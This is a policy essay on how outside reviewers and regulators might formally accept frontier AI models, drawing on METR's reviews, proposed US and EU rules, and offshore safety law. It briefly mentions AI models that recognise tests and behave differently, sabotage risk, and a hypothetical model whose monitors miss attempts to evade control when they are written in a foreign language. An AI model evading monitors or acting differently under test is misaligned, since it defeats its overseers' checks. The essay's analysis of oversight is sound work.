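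*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on a bill that would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block some models. The Senate negotiators, who include the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by mid-September. Combining the duty with the power to block models would follow the British pattern, provided the text says that a decision not to block a model does not fulfil the duty.

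### Can a reviewer check claims without the developer's data?

METR has been able to see more than the public. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of a sabotage report, along with other material, for its review in early 2026. In its October review, METR reported that examples withheld from the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

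The public then has to trust METR's judgement of evidence the public cannot see. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers speed up too. That is a legitimate concern, but the redactions prevent other experts from checking METR's conclusion.

METR also depends on Anthropic's permission. The *Washington Examiner* article describes the strongest independent evaluators, including METR, as small groups that rely on whatever access they can negotiate. A reviewer in that position has a reason to soften its criticism, because the developer could respond by sharing less next time. METR's published criticisms suggest that it has not softened them much so far.

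In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only query a model and read its answers will miss too much, and that they should also be able to examine the model's inner workings and the company's documents. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the company. If audits were labeled this way, readers could at least tell how much the auditor had been able to see.

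HSE also relies on facts that it has not verified, but it can demand more information, send inspectors and prosecute a company that misleads it. Fire walls are also easier to test than AI models, which can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently because of it. A reviewer of AI models therefore needs more access than an offshore assessor, but usually has less.

### When does a model need a fresh review?

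Offshore operators seldom make the material changes that need a new acceptance, but AI developers may change a model several times in a year.

An outside review can be out of date by the time it is finished. METR reviewed a version of Anthropic's sabotage report dated 11 February 2026, received another version on 3 March, and had to write a second review. Its October review assessed the level of risk in July. If a developer makes an important change every six weeks and a thorough review takes ten, customers will always be using a version that nobody outside the company has finished reviewing.

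Laws have used two kinds of trigger. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any "subsequent substantial modification", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The June draft would have required a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, and publication of material changes to a safety framework within 30 days. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the framework requirements closely tracked state law.

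The other trigger is a reason to believe that the company's argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. Under the EU code, the company should then update its report. It should normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

The European trigger is better for safety, because a model can become more dangerous without further training. A developer might get a favourable review for a model with no internet access, then connect it to the internet and let it run for days without supervision. The model would be the same, but the argument that it could not reach other computers would no longer hold. A rule based on computation would not be triggered by this change. The weakness of the European rule is that the developer usually has to notice the problem first.

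*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, recommends that institutions continuously monitor the assumptions in an AI safety case and revoke certification immediately if new evidence invalidates them. Other researchers have proposed partly automating this work, so that a change in a safety measurement would prompt the company to recheck the claims that rely on it. This would be quicker than waiting for an annual review, but it would not detect a danger that nobody had thought to measure.

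### Can the reviewer stop the model?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop it more easily than an operator can stop an oil platform. OpenAI's central system, for example, can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But if a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may have downloaded them, and an order to the developer will not delete those copies. For such models, permission before release matters much more than a power to block them later.

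METR and the UK AI Security Institute cannot order anyone to stop. The American bills would give the government that power, but they would require very different amounts of proof. An official who has the power may be slow to use it, as Norway's regulator was at Goliat. An order to stop could cut off a service to hospitals and banks without warning, and the company would publicly emphasize that.

### The case for formal acceptance

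People who want formal acceptance usually begin by arguing that voluntary promises are weak. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups called for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent auditing. They pointed out that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. METR's dependence on Anthropic for evidence supports this point.

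A second argument is that the developer should bear the burden of proof, because it has the evidence and earns the money. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Marie Buhl and colleagues, 2024) similarly says that safety cases could be useful to regulators as well as to companies, because developers need to explain why a system is safe enough. But unless the reviewer then decides whether the explanation is good enough, a developer can submit a poor one and carry on.

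Formal acceptance might also make the developer more careful beforehand, as HSE believed it had done with offshore operators. An AI company that expected a competent official to ask for its incident logs would have good reason to read them first.

### The fear of a licence and a shield

Critics of acceptance worry that it would become a licence, which would keep out small competitors and give officials too much power over which companies succeed. Established companies can afford large compliance departments, and OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. They also worry that an administration could delay a developer for political reasons. This fear seems to be partly behind Anthropic's draft, which Hashim describes as the work of a company that a capricious executive branch had targeted.

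These are good arguments for published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, but weaker ones against requiring permission at all, because the government already delays releases without a statute. That practice gives developers less protection than a licensing law might.

The other worry is that a company could use acceptance to deflect blame, by telling a court, its customers and its own engineers that an expert body had found the model safe. Competition between private reviewers would make this worse. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that if evaluators can certify themselves, as Anthropic's draft would allow, they will compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft forbids payments that depend on the result of an evaluation, but a developer could still hire a more agreeable evaluator the following year.

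This objection is the more serious one for safety. Reviewers of AI systems currently work with incomplete evidence and immature tests, so they probably miss a large share of the important flaws. If so, by the earlier break-even calculation, even a small loss of care by the developer could cancel the benefit of review. Legislators can refuse to make acceptance a defence in court, but they cannot stop engineers from feeling that someone else has checked their work.

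Better evidence on that point would be fairly easy to collect. AI companies keep detailed records of their tests and monitoring, so a reviewer could check whether staff ran fewer tests in the months after a favourable review. None of the proposals requires this check.

### One review statement, written two ways

Suppose a review body examines an invented model called Kestrel. The developer reports that its monitors caught 93 of 100 planted attempts to evade human control. The reviewers find the test well designed but do not repeat it. They see a summary of real incidents but not the original logs. They could write:

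> **Approval.** We have evaluated Kestrel and approve it for release. Its safeguards are adequate, and the risk of catastrophic harm is low.

Or they could write:

> **Limited acceptance.** On the evidence listed below, the developer has made a reasoned case for offering Kestrel version 3 to business customers, on its own servers and without internet access, until 31 March. We relied on the developer's figure of 93 out of 100 and did not repeat the test. We did not see the incident logs, and we did not assess use inside the company. This acceptance ends if the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools, or learns that any fact we relied on is wrong. It must report any of these to us within 24 hours. The developer remains responsible for finding and reducing the risks from Kestrel, including those we did not consider.

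The first statement omits which version the reviewers approved and for what use. If the developer later connected Kestrel to the internet, its managers could claim in good faith that the approval still applied. The statement also omits that the 93 was the developer's own figure, so the managers might treat it as confirmed by an outside body.

Under the second, the developer has to check that the monitoring figure remains true, read the incident logs, assess the dangers of internal use and prepare a new case before the end of March. If an engineer discovered in February that the monitors missed attempts written in a foreign language, the acceptance would no longer hold, and the developer would need a new one before continuing.

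This gives the developer a strong reason not to look for errors, as does the Norwegian acknowledgement, which becomes invalid if the facts it relies on are wrong. The review body would therefore need to do spot checks, and might give a company a short time to fix its own mistake if it reports the mistake promptly and the danger is not immediate.

The wording alone would not settle who pays after an accident. If a statute made certification a defence, the limited acceptance might protect the developer despite its last sentence. Under ordinary negligence law, even the confident approval would only be evidence that the developer had taken care. The limited acceptance would be weaker evidence, because a claimant's lawyer could point to each item the reviewers had left for the developer to check and ask whether anyone had checked it.
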